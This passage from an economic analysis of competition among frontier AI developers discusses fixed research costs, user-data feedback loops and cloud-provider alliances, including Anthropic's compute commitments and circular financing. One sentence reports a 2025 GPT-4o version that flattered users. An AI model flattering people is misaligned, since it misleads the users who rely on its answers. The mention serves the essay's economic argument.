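| Spending needed to double quality | γ | Firms the market can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.3 | 3 |
| 100 times as much | 6.6 | 5 |
| 1,000 times as much | 10.0 | 6 |

When improvements are very expensive, outspending rivals wins few customers, so more firms survive. This may be true of AI. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, which by this reasoning suggests a market of five or six firms instead of two or three.

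But quality here means what customers will pay for, which can rise much faster than test scores. An agent that makes slightly fewer mistakes at each step may finish a long job that its competitors cannot. Doubling a model's value could then take much less than a hundredfold increase in spending, and the market would hold fewer firms. Better training methods would have the same effect if they let a developer raise quality for less money.

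*Technological concentrations*, a review in Times Higher Education, covers Sutton's later work, which examined technology in more detail. It describes a measure he called alpha, which is how far a firm can benefit from its spending on research. Alpha is low if customers' needs differ so much that better research wins over only a few of them. Frontier AI probably has a high alpha, since one research program can improve a model's coding, writing and medical advice together. The economies of scope that Vipra and Korinek describe would therefore strengthen Sutton's argument.

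Evidence from other industries supports Sutton's theory. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets in which technology sets the fixed cost with markets in which firms compete through research or advertising. The minimum level of concentration was lower in the first type, and it fell faster as market size increased. In relatively large markets, competition in research or advertising kept new firms out.

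Sutton's theory predicts a minimum level of concentration, but the actual level can be higher. Peretto (1996), in *Sunk costs, market structure, and growth*, also treats research as part of the fixed cost. He finds that the same conditions can lead to more than one outcome, depending on how firms expect their rivals to behave. So even good estimates of costs and demand may not be enough to predict how many AI developers will survive.

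### What Anthropic spends on research

Anthropic's stock market filing offers a partial test of the two models. As sales grow, research spending should stay roughly flat if technology sets the fixed cost, but rise if Sutton is right. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware, which analyzed the filing and estimated the research spending.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
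| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| Compute for serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
| Research and internal compute as a share of revenue | 103% | 36% | |

Research spending clearly isn't fixed. At Anthropic, it rose almost fivefold in a year and accounted for about 71 cents of every extra dollar spent on compute, so it is hard to describe as a fixed cost of entering the market. These figures include some Claude use by staff in their own work, which the filing does not separate from research.

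But sales grew even faster, and research spending fell from 103% of revenue to 36%. In the simple version of Sutton's model, that share would stay the same. If it kept falling across the industry, the market could support more developers.

The fall in research spending as a share of revenue may not last. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it chose much of its 2026 capacity before it knew how quickly sales would grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. If research and internal use took the same 66% share as in 2026, they would cost about $68 billion a year, as much as Anthropic's entire revenue at its third-quarter pace. Revenue will probably be higher by then, but research would have to take a much smaller share of the new compute for its cost to stay near 36% of revenue.

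Anthropic's high margins also don't necessarily mean that the market has room for another developer. In the first half of 2026, it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, but it still made an operating loss, mainly because of research. By the third quarter, the loss was only about 3% of revenue. This is close to the point where entry stops in the Cournot example, at which profit before fixed costs just covers them. OpenAI's losses are much larger, so the market may have more frontier developers than its revenue can support.

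One company's sales can grow because it takes customers from others, so total industry sales are a better test. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that customers spent $3 billion on generative AI in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone took in about $27 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the market grew at least 36-fold. Under the Cournot formula, if the fixed cost stayed the same, a market with room for two firms would have room for 17 after growing that much.

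The group at the frontier has hardly changed. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta were the five companies with the best models on the LMSYS leaderboard in September 2024, and Epoch lists the same five as the largest users of compute among frontier developers at the end of 2025. Their costs have risen about as fast as the market. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on the compute to train frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, a rate that would multiply it roughly thirtyfold over three years.

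Sutton's model fits this record better than a model with a given fixed cost. Demand has grown enormously, the leaders have spent more, and newcomers have mostly entered below the frontier. But three years is a short time to build a frontier developer, and five firms are still more than the two in airliners. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, similarly predicts room for several companies, as in cloud computing, but only for those that can keep investing on a massive scale.

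### User data as a second source of scale

A large developer may also have a better product because it has more users. Their requests and corrections can help train the next model, which attracts more users. In *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, Werbach (2020) saw this loop as a new force for concentration in digital markets. Narechania makes a similar argument but stresses timing, because the first product on the market gets recent and relevant data from real customers before any competitor does.

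A data loop differs from the network effect that helped Facebook. People join Facebook because their friends are there, but nobody gets a better answer from ChatGPT just because a friend uses it. Extra requests help the developer only if it can learn something new from them.

The benefit usually shrinks as data accumulates. Suppose a model's error rate halves each time its developer collects four times as much data, and the leader always has four times as much as its rival. Early on, the leader might err in 4% of cases and the rival in 8%. After both have collected 16 times as much, the rates are 1% and 2%, and fewer customers will notice the difference. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans compares training data to textbooks and a data loop to an active study group, which can help a poorer student catch up with a richer one. Korinek and Vipra summarize his research as finding that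 learning from users can favor the firm that is behind if the returns to data fall quickly enough.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data matters much. They point to OpenAI's trouble in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, which suggests that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. They also argue that progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a difficult problem, such as one in mathematics, and software checks the results. The training then strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Developers need good problems, reliable checks and virtual environments for practice, all of which they can build without many users. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), an article in a law and technology journal, likewise calls officials' worries about control of data overstated.

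The history of chatbots supports them. ChatGPT has had far more users than any competing AI service, yet OpenAI lost its lead with business customers to Anthropic. Whatever OpenAI learned from hundreds of millions of conversations did not stop Anthropic from catching up.

Coding agents are a harder case. When an agent works on a company's software, the record can include a real task, several attempts, the results of automatic tests and the changes a programmer kept. This is close to the data used in reinforcement learning. A developer with many such records could turn them into practice problems or use them to find the kinds of work its model fails at. Goldstein and Salib consider a similar possibility, in which a model learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person on site, but they doubt that the amount of data would matter more than good design.

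A developer with few customers could pay programmers to create such tasks, so user data would make research cheaper for the leader without preventing others from doing it. In the Cournot example, the leader would have a lower fixed cost than its rivals, and the market might hold fewer of them.

Anthropic has led in business spending on models since mid-2025, by Menlo's count, so it should be pulling away if coding records give a large advantage. But Parekh found Anthropic's best public model tied with OpenAI's on Epoch's index in late 2026. Many companies also use several developers' models, so Anthropic's competitors can learn from some of the same customers. The tie is only weak evidence against a loop, because OpenAI could have made up for having less data with more computing power or better ideas.

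In business use more generally, the most valuable data may belong to the customer. Korinek and Vipra describe a manufacturer that adapts a model with its own records of machinery, product quality and deliveries. The manufacturer could use the same records to adapt a rival developer's model. The first developer gains a lasting advantage only if its contract lets it learn from the data or if the customer finds switching too much trouble. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* (2024) treats this reluctance to switch as a separate force for concentration, because it protects the leading product even if that product stops improving.

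Korinek and Vipra note that simulated environments and machine-generated data let developers substitute computing power for data from people. A new developer can then manage without a billion users, but it has to build the environments and pay for the computing power before its first sale. Reinforcement learning may therefore weaken the data loop while raising the fixed cost of reaching the frontier.

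## What the alliances contain

OpenAI and Anthropic both needed vast amounts of computing power before they had much to sell, so they turned to the companies that rent it out. In the early alliances, a cloud provider invested a few billion dollars, and the developer spent much of it on the provider's computers. Both developers now buy from many suppliers, some of which also own part of them, lend them money or sell their models. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had commitments of about $900 billion.

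In *On Labs and Fabs* (2024), Tomás Aguirre mapped 25 leading companies, from the makers of chip-printing machines to AI developers. The AI developers' partnerships were mostly with cloud providers. Chip companies have since become partners too. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all provide chips for Anthropic, and each has agreed to invest in it or lend to it.

### The first three partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the early contracts. The agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions and hand over documents, and this material runs to September 2024. The staff blacked out many passages and often left companies unnamed, so it isn't always clear which partnership a contract term comes from.

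| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Cloud spending the developer promised | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, before Amazon's second $4 billion investment | At least $3 billion |

The investments total $24.3 billion. In return, the cloud providers received equity or a claim on profits, and reportedly a share of the revenue from their partners' models. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no voting rights. Microsoft could reportedly collect up to $92 billion of OpenAI's profits.

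The FTC's staff call the second row of the table circular spending, because the investor gets much of its money back as cloud revenue. Internal documents from several companies linked the investment to the cloud contract, although one company said publicly that different teams had negotiated the two. One provider listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another provider thought it was taking little risk, because if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself.

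The contracts also gave cloud providers some influence. At least one provider could consult its partner's leaders and hear about important decisions in advance. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Some terms restricted where a developer could buy or sell. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its only cloud provider since 2019. At least one developer could not release a model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better version for customers who bought from it directly. These limits gave businesses less reason to bypass the cloud provider.

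Technical knowledge also moved between the partners. One cloud provider described its alliance as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and one respondent called this the main way of passing on technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, staff, computing power and data to carry on the work alone.

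Cloud providers also saw their partners' finances and plans. One received weekly revenue trends. Another compared its partner to a crystal ball, because the partner's requirements showed what kind of data centers the whole industry would need in a few years.

The developers got large discounts on computing, sometimes much larger than the ones cloud providers advertise. They also got help from the providers' engineers and a say in the design of new chips. Anthropic, for example, works with Amazon on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which in 2020 was one of the five largest publicly known in the world.

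### How OpenAI loosened its tie to Microsoft

OpenAI gradually regained the freedom to use other suppliers. In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal, which let it match a rival's offer before OpenAI could go elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. That summer, OpenAI agreed to run some services on Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that tracks Microsoft for its clients.

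Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By then, one supplier was unlikely to be enough for OpenAI. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) reports that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending, far more than Microsoft would have wanted to finance.

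OpenAI made a similar alliance with Amazon in February 2026. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium chips. Amazon also became the only outside cloud provider to offer OpenAI Frontier, a platform for running teams of AI agents. Directions on Microsoft notes that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action.

Two months later, the partners rewrote their contract again. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and technology through 2032, but OpenAI may now license them to others. OpenAI's products still appear first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its own revenue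 through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

Microsoft gave up control over where OpenAI buys and sells but kept a claim on its income and access to its technology. The strictest exclusivity terms in the study's three partnerships were gone within two years of the FTC's cutoff date.

OpenAI also has deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Oracle expected to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers, with OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX. The AMD deal covers six gigawatts of chips, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advised OpenAI on it. One gigawatt is about as much electricity as 750,000 American homes use.

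### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic added Microsoft as its third cloud provider in November 2025. It promised to spend $30 billion with Microsoft, while Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Anthropic's spending commitment to Microsoft has since grown by half, and it has signed larger contracts elsewhere.

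Its stock market filing gives the terms. Most of the amounts below come from the November 2 version, which Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) breaks down by supplier.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, through equipment leases | About $161 billion | Five years for the main lease | Only after a default |
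| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only for a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | Only for a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Nscale, a British cloud company | $44.6 billion | 2033 | Possibly, if Nscale delivers late |

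The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so Anthropic pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Its minimum commitment to Google is $121.3 billion by July 2033, up from $114.5 billion in the filing a week earlier. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Google's services by then, it would still owe the other $41.3 billion.

Anthropic rents data centers full of Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under much looser contracts. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) explains that $120.5 billion is a ceiling. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, but the firm periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $19 billion for 2027 and nothing after June.

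SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, can also leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose this capacity if SpaceX wants it back. But SpaceX would give up a lot of money, since it attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The two companies became partners in May, three months after SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, publicly called Claude "misanthropic and evil."

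Nscale is a much younger and smaller supplier than Amazon or Google. It was two years old when it signed the contract, and its 2025 revenue was $33 million. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) reports that Nscale had not yet arranged the financing to build what it had promised. If Nscale misses its deadlines, Anthropic may be able to end the contract without paying. Nscale plans to supply the capacity from a site in West Virginia, and Anthropic has begun talks about a second building there.

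Other young companies have won large contracts. Lambda, an American cloud company, is to receive $41.3 billion through 2034. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* also lists a reported $50 billion deal with Fluidstack and a $10 billion deal with Volta, a startup that was only months old.

Through a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is moving toward leasing its own chips, which other companies house and run. The program is meant to make it less dependent on cloud providers that compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years developing to spread its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A developer that can run its models on several kinds of chip can switch suppliers more easily, though it still has to pay for any capacity it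 has already booked.

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments have ranged from $518 billion to about $900 billion in a little over a month. Journalists worked from different versions of the filing and included different items.

The lowest figure comes from the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, and covers the six partners in the first column below. In October, MarketWatch estimated $807 billion of potential spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The second column is reconstructed from the contracts in the public filing, and its total matches MarketWatch's estimate.

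| Billions of dollars | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| SpaceX, at its ceiling | 84.5 | 120.5 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| AMD | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Nscale and Lambda | | 85.9 |
| More Google-designed chips, for 2028 to 2031 | | 150.0 |
| **Total** | **518.2** | **807.0** |

New and larger contracts explain just under half of the $289 billion difference. The rest is for more tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Anthropic expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on these additional chips, and the reconstruction uses the higher figure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) describes that spending as still under negotiation and gives a total of about $750 billion. Forlini adds the same chips to a smaller set of contracts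 worth $417 billion, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion.

Anthropic then published its own totals, $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Those figures exclude the chips for 2028 to 2031, which would take the total past $1 trillion. The suppliers named so far, including AMD and Lambda, account for about $664 billion. Much of the rest is probably data center rent, since the payments continue to 2045 and the last of the named cloud contracts ends in 2036.

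Anthropic may not have to pay all of this. About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and official approvals. The remaining 76%, around $682 billion, is a better estimate of what Anthropic would owe if its sales disappoint. The 80% of the $518 billion plan that is firm matches the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom.

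The payments are also spread over nearly two decades. Half of the November 2 total is due by the end of 2030. In the year to September 2027, Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion, slightly more than its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

### Selling through the cloud companies

Many businesses buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. In 2025, sales through Amazon and Google brought in $2.16 billion, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on those sales, which Reuters calculates as roughly 16 cents per dollar.

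Dependence on these sales grew quickly and then leveled off. They made up 11% of revenue in 2023 and 32% in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the share was 48%, even though Microsoft had joined the other two by then.

The fee may have risen sharply. Cloud sales came to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's fees to partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times. If that whole increase went to the three cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents per dollar of sales, more than twice the 2025 rate. Their actual cut is probably lower, because the increase includes fees to other partners.

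Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies' sales networks bring in customers faster than any one company could. It also warned that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and could use them when deciding how much compute to give Anthropic and how hard to sell its products. They also handle much of its cash. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed.

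### Money that comes back

Amazon's alliance with Anthropic shows how circular financing works. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). By the October filing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in total and could add another $15 billion.

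The exchange affects Amazon's accounts in several ways. When Amazon invests, it swaps cash for an asset, so the investment does not reduce its profit. When Anthropic pays for compute, Amazon records a sale. When Anthropic's valuation rises, Amazon can record a gain on its stake without selling anything. Cape Fear Advisors cite one quarter when Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain, mainly on its Anthropic shares.

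An investment that returns as sales also costs the investor less than it seems. Suppose Amazon invests $100, Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud, and the service costs Amazon $60 to provide. Amazon has then paid $60 for shares worth $100, so it loses $60 if the shares become worthless.

Spread evenly, Anthropic's $110 billion commitment comes to $11 billion a year, so Amazon would receive payments equal to its $18 billion in about 20 months. But even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, that will cover only 30% of the commitment, and the rest must come from customers, lenders and other investors.

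By this measure, Anthropic's alliances have become less circular since the FTC's study. In 2024, Anthropic had promised to spend about as much with Amazon and Google as they had invested in it, or more. It has now promised to spend five or six times as much with each company as that company has invested. Google's investment has grown from $2.55 billion to about $23 billion, while the spending it can expect from Anthropic has grown from $3 billion to more than $121 billion.

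OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also exceed Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025, or nearly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, according to figures cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion by late 2024.

Critics say that circular deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is. Anthropic's cash balance suggests that this has not been a large problem at the company so far. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his reading of the filing that by the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore spent less than $10 billion more than it took in from customers and other sources, and had not yet spent most of its suppliers' investments on their products. That could change as the much larger bills for 2027 fall due.

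Broadcom's deal is more circular than Amazon's, because Broadcom can lend Anthropic the money to rent chips that Broadcom sells. Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion, before interest, for a five-year lease of TPU capacity. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that Broadcom's loans could cover about a third of this. Anthropic may lose access to the loans when it needs them, because a default could require it to pay much of the rent at once and limit its right to borrow.

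The loans would be convertible notes, a form of debt that the lender can exchange for shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), the interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the debt at 85% of the market price, so every $85 it is owed buys $100 of shares. Amazon and Google have together offered up to $35 billion in convertible notes, and Google ties part of its money to Anthropic's leases or the installation of equipment.

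Banks and investment firms provide much of the money to buy the chips. In October 2026, they agreed to put $63 billion into a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. An earlier deal of the same kind, called Big Sky, raised $35 billion. Anthropic gets to use the equipment without borrowing the money itself, and Broadcom makes its sale up front.

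Broadcom also guarantees part of the lenders' money in the $63 billion deal. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $60 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $16.5 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs would be harder to rent out again than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them.

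Anthropic told investors that going public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. It listed its shares on November 19. Its partners arranged to increase their stakes at the same time through a planned $26 billion private share sale, whose buyers included Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

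## Whether the alliances shut rivals out or create them

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and competitors. A supplier in that position could weaken a rival by charging it more or making it wait for chips. But Anthropic might not have become a serious rival without its suppliers' money and computers. The alliances probably increased competition at the frontier by helping two new developers reach it. It is much less certain that the next newcomer could get the same help.

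### Ability, incentive and harm

Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or raising its price, so that they compete less well. For example, if a brewery bought the only bottle factory in a region, it could stop selling bottles to other breweries. According to PYMNTS's *Incentives to Foreclose*, European officials assess such mergers in three steps, asking whether the merged firm could cut off its rivals or worsen their terms, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer. The guidelines behind this test date from 2008. In *Scale On Up* (2026), Weil expects a revised version by the end of 2026, and comments from ERT (2026), a group of large European companies, indicate that the draft still treats ability and incentive separately.

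The questions that apply to a merger also apply to an alliance in which a cloud provider sells compute to a developer, owns part of that developer and competes with it.

The provider can seriously harm the developer only if the developer has nowhere else to go, as was the case for many developers in 2023. FTC staff describe waits of several months for AI chips at the major clouds, and one developer called access impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. A cloud provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups, which needed short bursts of capacity and could not commit to long contracts. Another internal document includes a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and a mention of hoarding.

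Large customers were clearly crowding out small ones, but the staff cite no case of a provider turning developers away to protect its partner. Compute is still scarce, though developers now have more suppliers, including young cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. No single provider could easily cut off Anthropic, which has long contracts with several, but a startup with no contract is much easier to shut out.

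A cloud provider's incentive to refuse compute to a developer depends on how much profit it would lose and how much it could gain. Suppose the provider rents a developer $100 of compute that costs $60 to supply. The developer uses it to sell $200 of answers, pays $50 in other costs and makes $50 in profit. If the provider refuses to supply the compute, it loses $40 in profit, but some of the developer's customers may switch to the provider's own model. The provider would make $90 on the same $200 of sales, because it gets the compute at cost.

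Suppose 25% of the customers switch to the provider's model and 40% switch to a second developer that rents from the same provider.

| Situation | Profit lost by refusing | Profit gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity, no stakes in either developer | $40.00 | $38.50 | –$1.50 |
| Spare capacity, 20% stake in the second developer | $40.00 | $42.50 | +$2.50 |
| Shortage, 20% stake in the second developer | $0 | $16.50 | +$16.50 |
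| Shortage, 27% stake in the developer it refuses | $13.50 | $12.50 | –$1.00 |

A compute shortage matters more here than ownership. When compute is scarce, a provider that refuses a rival can rent the same machines to someone else at the same price, so it loses no revenue. The provider gains less from its own model than it would without a shortage, because it can't rent out the machines that model uses, but lost compute sales no longer offset that gain.

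A provider's stake in a developer protects that developer from being refused compute, a protection that an independent startup lacks. With these numbers, and if the provider has no stake in any other developer, refusing is profitable in a shortage only if the share of the developer's lost customers who switch to the provider's model is larger than the provider's stake. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026). It would therefore have to win over more than 27% of the customers OpenAI lost, and even more to make up for its share of OpenAI's revenue.

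A provider could deliver the newest chips to a rival a few months late or offer it a smaller discount, which would be harder for officials to detect than an outright refusal.

Harm to competition is the hardest step to prove. With eight developers offering competitive models, losing one small startup would hardly affect prices. The damage could still be large if that startup would have grown into a major competitor like Anthropic, but officials would have to show this while the startup had little track record.

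### Switching costs and shared information

Even a developer with other offers may find it hard to leave its cloud provider. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. The FTC's staff point out that Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, and that Amazon's equivalent works only with Amazon's. A developer that changes both cloud and chip has to rewrite the software that controls the chips, and may have to pay a fee to move its data. Anthropic has spent years making its models run on several kinds of chip, which few startups could afford.

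Spending commitments can also shut out rival cloud companies. Suppose Anthropic owes Amazon $11 billion for a year's capacity under a take-or-pay contract, and a new cloud company offers the same capacity for $6 billion. Switching would raise Anthropic's bill to $17 billion, so the newcomer gets no business. It can compete only for what Anthropic needs beyond its commitments. So far that has been a lot, as the contracts with Nscale and Lambda show. If demand for AI fell, the older contracts could cover all the capacity needed.

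Cloud providers can also learn from the developers they host. One company in the FTC's study described a risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. Providers run marketplaces where customers choose among many developers' models. At least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models and other developers' models, and considered the figures in business decisions. A startup that sells through such a marketplace could therefore reveal to the provider which of its products are worth copying, even if the two have no alliance.

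### When a company owns part of its rival

A company that owns part of a competitor has less reason to take customers from it. In the earlier Cournot example, the price with two firms is $40. If one firm owns 20% of the other, without any say in how it is run, the price rises to about $42. The investing firm cuts its output from 30 units to about 26, because taking profit from the other firm reduces the return on its own stake. The other firm expands from 30 units to 32, and its profit rises from $900 to $1,033.

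Google owns part of Anthropic, one of its competitors. Economists sometimes account for such stakes by adding to the HHI the product of the two firms' market shares and the fraction that one owns of the other. If Google had 10% of API spending, Anthropic had 55%, and Google owned 15% of Anthropic, this would add 0.15 × 10 × 55, or about 83 points, to an index already near 4,000. A full merger would add 1,100.

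The supply contract may soften competition more than the shares do. In the cloud example, the provider makes $90 by winning $200 of sales from the developer, but it loses $40 in compute profits if the developer then rents less. Owning 20% of the developer adds only $10 to that loss. A take-or-pay contract weakens this effect, because the developer has to pay for the compute anyway.

Some investors have stakes in several developers. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and agreed to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft and Nvidia have backed both. These investors could profit if the two developers stopped undercutting each other, but they would need a way to make that happen. Amazon's and Google's early shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Microsoft has had more influence at OpenAI. Sharma cites court documents in which Microsoft executives gave their views on who should sit on OpenAI's board during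 the crisis of November 2023, when the directors briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

Nvidia could also favor the companies it invests in by giving them chips first. Jing, who worked on the FTC's study, argues that Nvidia has a reason to do this because it owns parts of OpenAI and xAI and sells chips to their competitors. She knows of no public evidence that it has done so. She also thinks Nvidia's duty to shareholders would require such favoritism. That seems too strong, because favoritism would make Nvidia more dependent on a few customers and give the others more reason to buy from AMD or use Google's chips.

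### Who controls what an inventor needs

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predicted in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) that a few established companies would control the market for models. They drew on the economist David Teece's theory of who profits from an invention. Inventors do well if they can prevent copying. Otherwise, the profits tend to go to whoever controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to turn the invention into a successful product. A small company that discovers a drug, for example, may need a large one to run the trials and sell it.

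In their view, control of complementary assets will keep capable newcomers out of AI long after patents and secrecy no longer can. They name six such assets: computing systems, the ability to serve models to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, large private datasets, and user-generated data. Companies that control these could confine newcomers to building applications on other firms' models, much as app developers depend on smartphone makers. They note that a few firms often dominated earlier industries, including aerospace and disk drives, even as products improved quickly and the technology spread.

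OpenAI and Anthropic have not ended up in that subordinate role, but they had to give the owners of the assets shares, technology and a cut of their sales in exchange for access. Compute fits the theory best of the six. Benchmarks fit it poorly, since independent groups such as Epoch publish many of them.

The prediction looks more accurate for some less successful startups. The former head of Inflection AI went on to run Microsoft's AI division, the former head of Adept took over an AI unit at Amazon, and the former head of Character.ai became one of three leaders of Google's Gemini project. The FTC's staff ask whether such deals, together with the alliances, will concentrate scarce talent in a few firms.

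### What would have happened without the alliances

Goldstein and Salib write that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of money and huge data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. Both took money from large technology companies, which Goldstein and Salib consider normal because new ventures often get their capital from companies that have already succeeded. No cloud company owns either developer outright, and Microsoft and OpenAI have quarreled as often as they have cooperated.

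Competition between cloud companies helped OpenAI get that money. In emails that Sharma cites, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, doubted that a breakthrough was near. His worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon's cloud and produce a major innovation that Microsoft's competitors could use. Sharma takes this as evidence that Microsoft invested to protect its cloud business. The emails also suggest that a small developer could bargain for better terms because several cloud companies wanted it.

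Without the alliances, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed other investors. xAI reached the frontier without a comparable alliance with a cloud company, but few founders can raise money as Elon Musk can. The FTC's staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and compute for OpenAI and Anthropic, but could not tell whether the developers could have obtained either without accepting the alliances' other terms. The alternative to an alliance might have been a sale to a larger company, or the kind of hiring deal that ended Inflection's independence.

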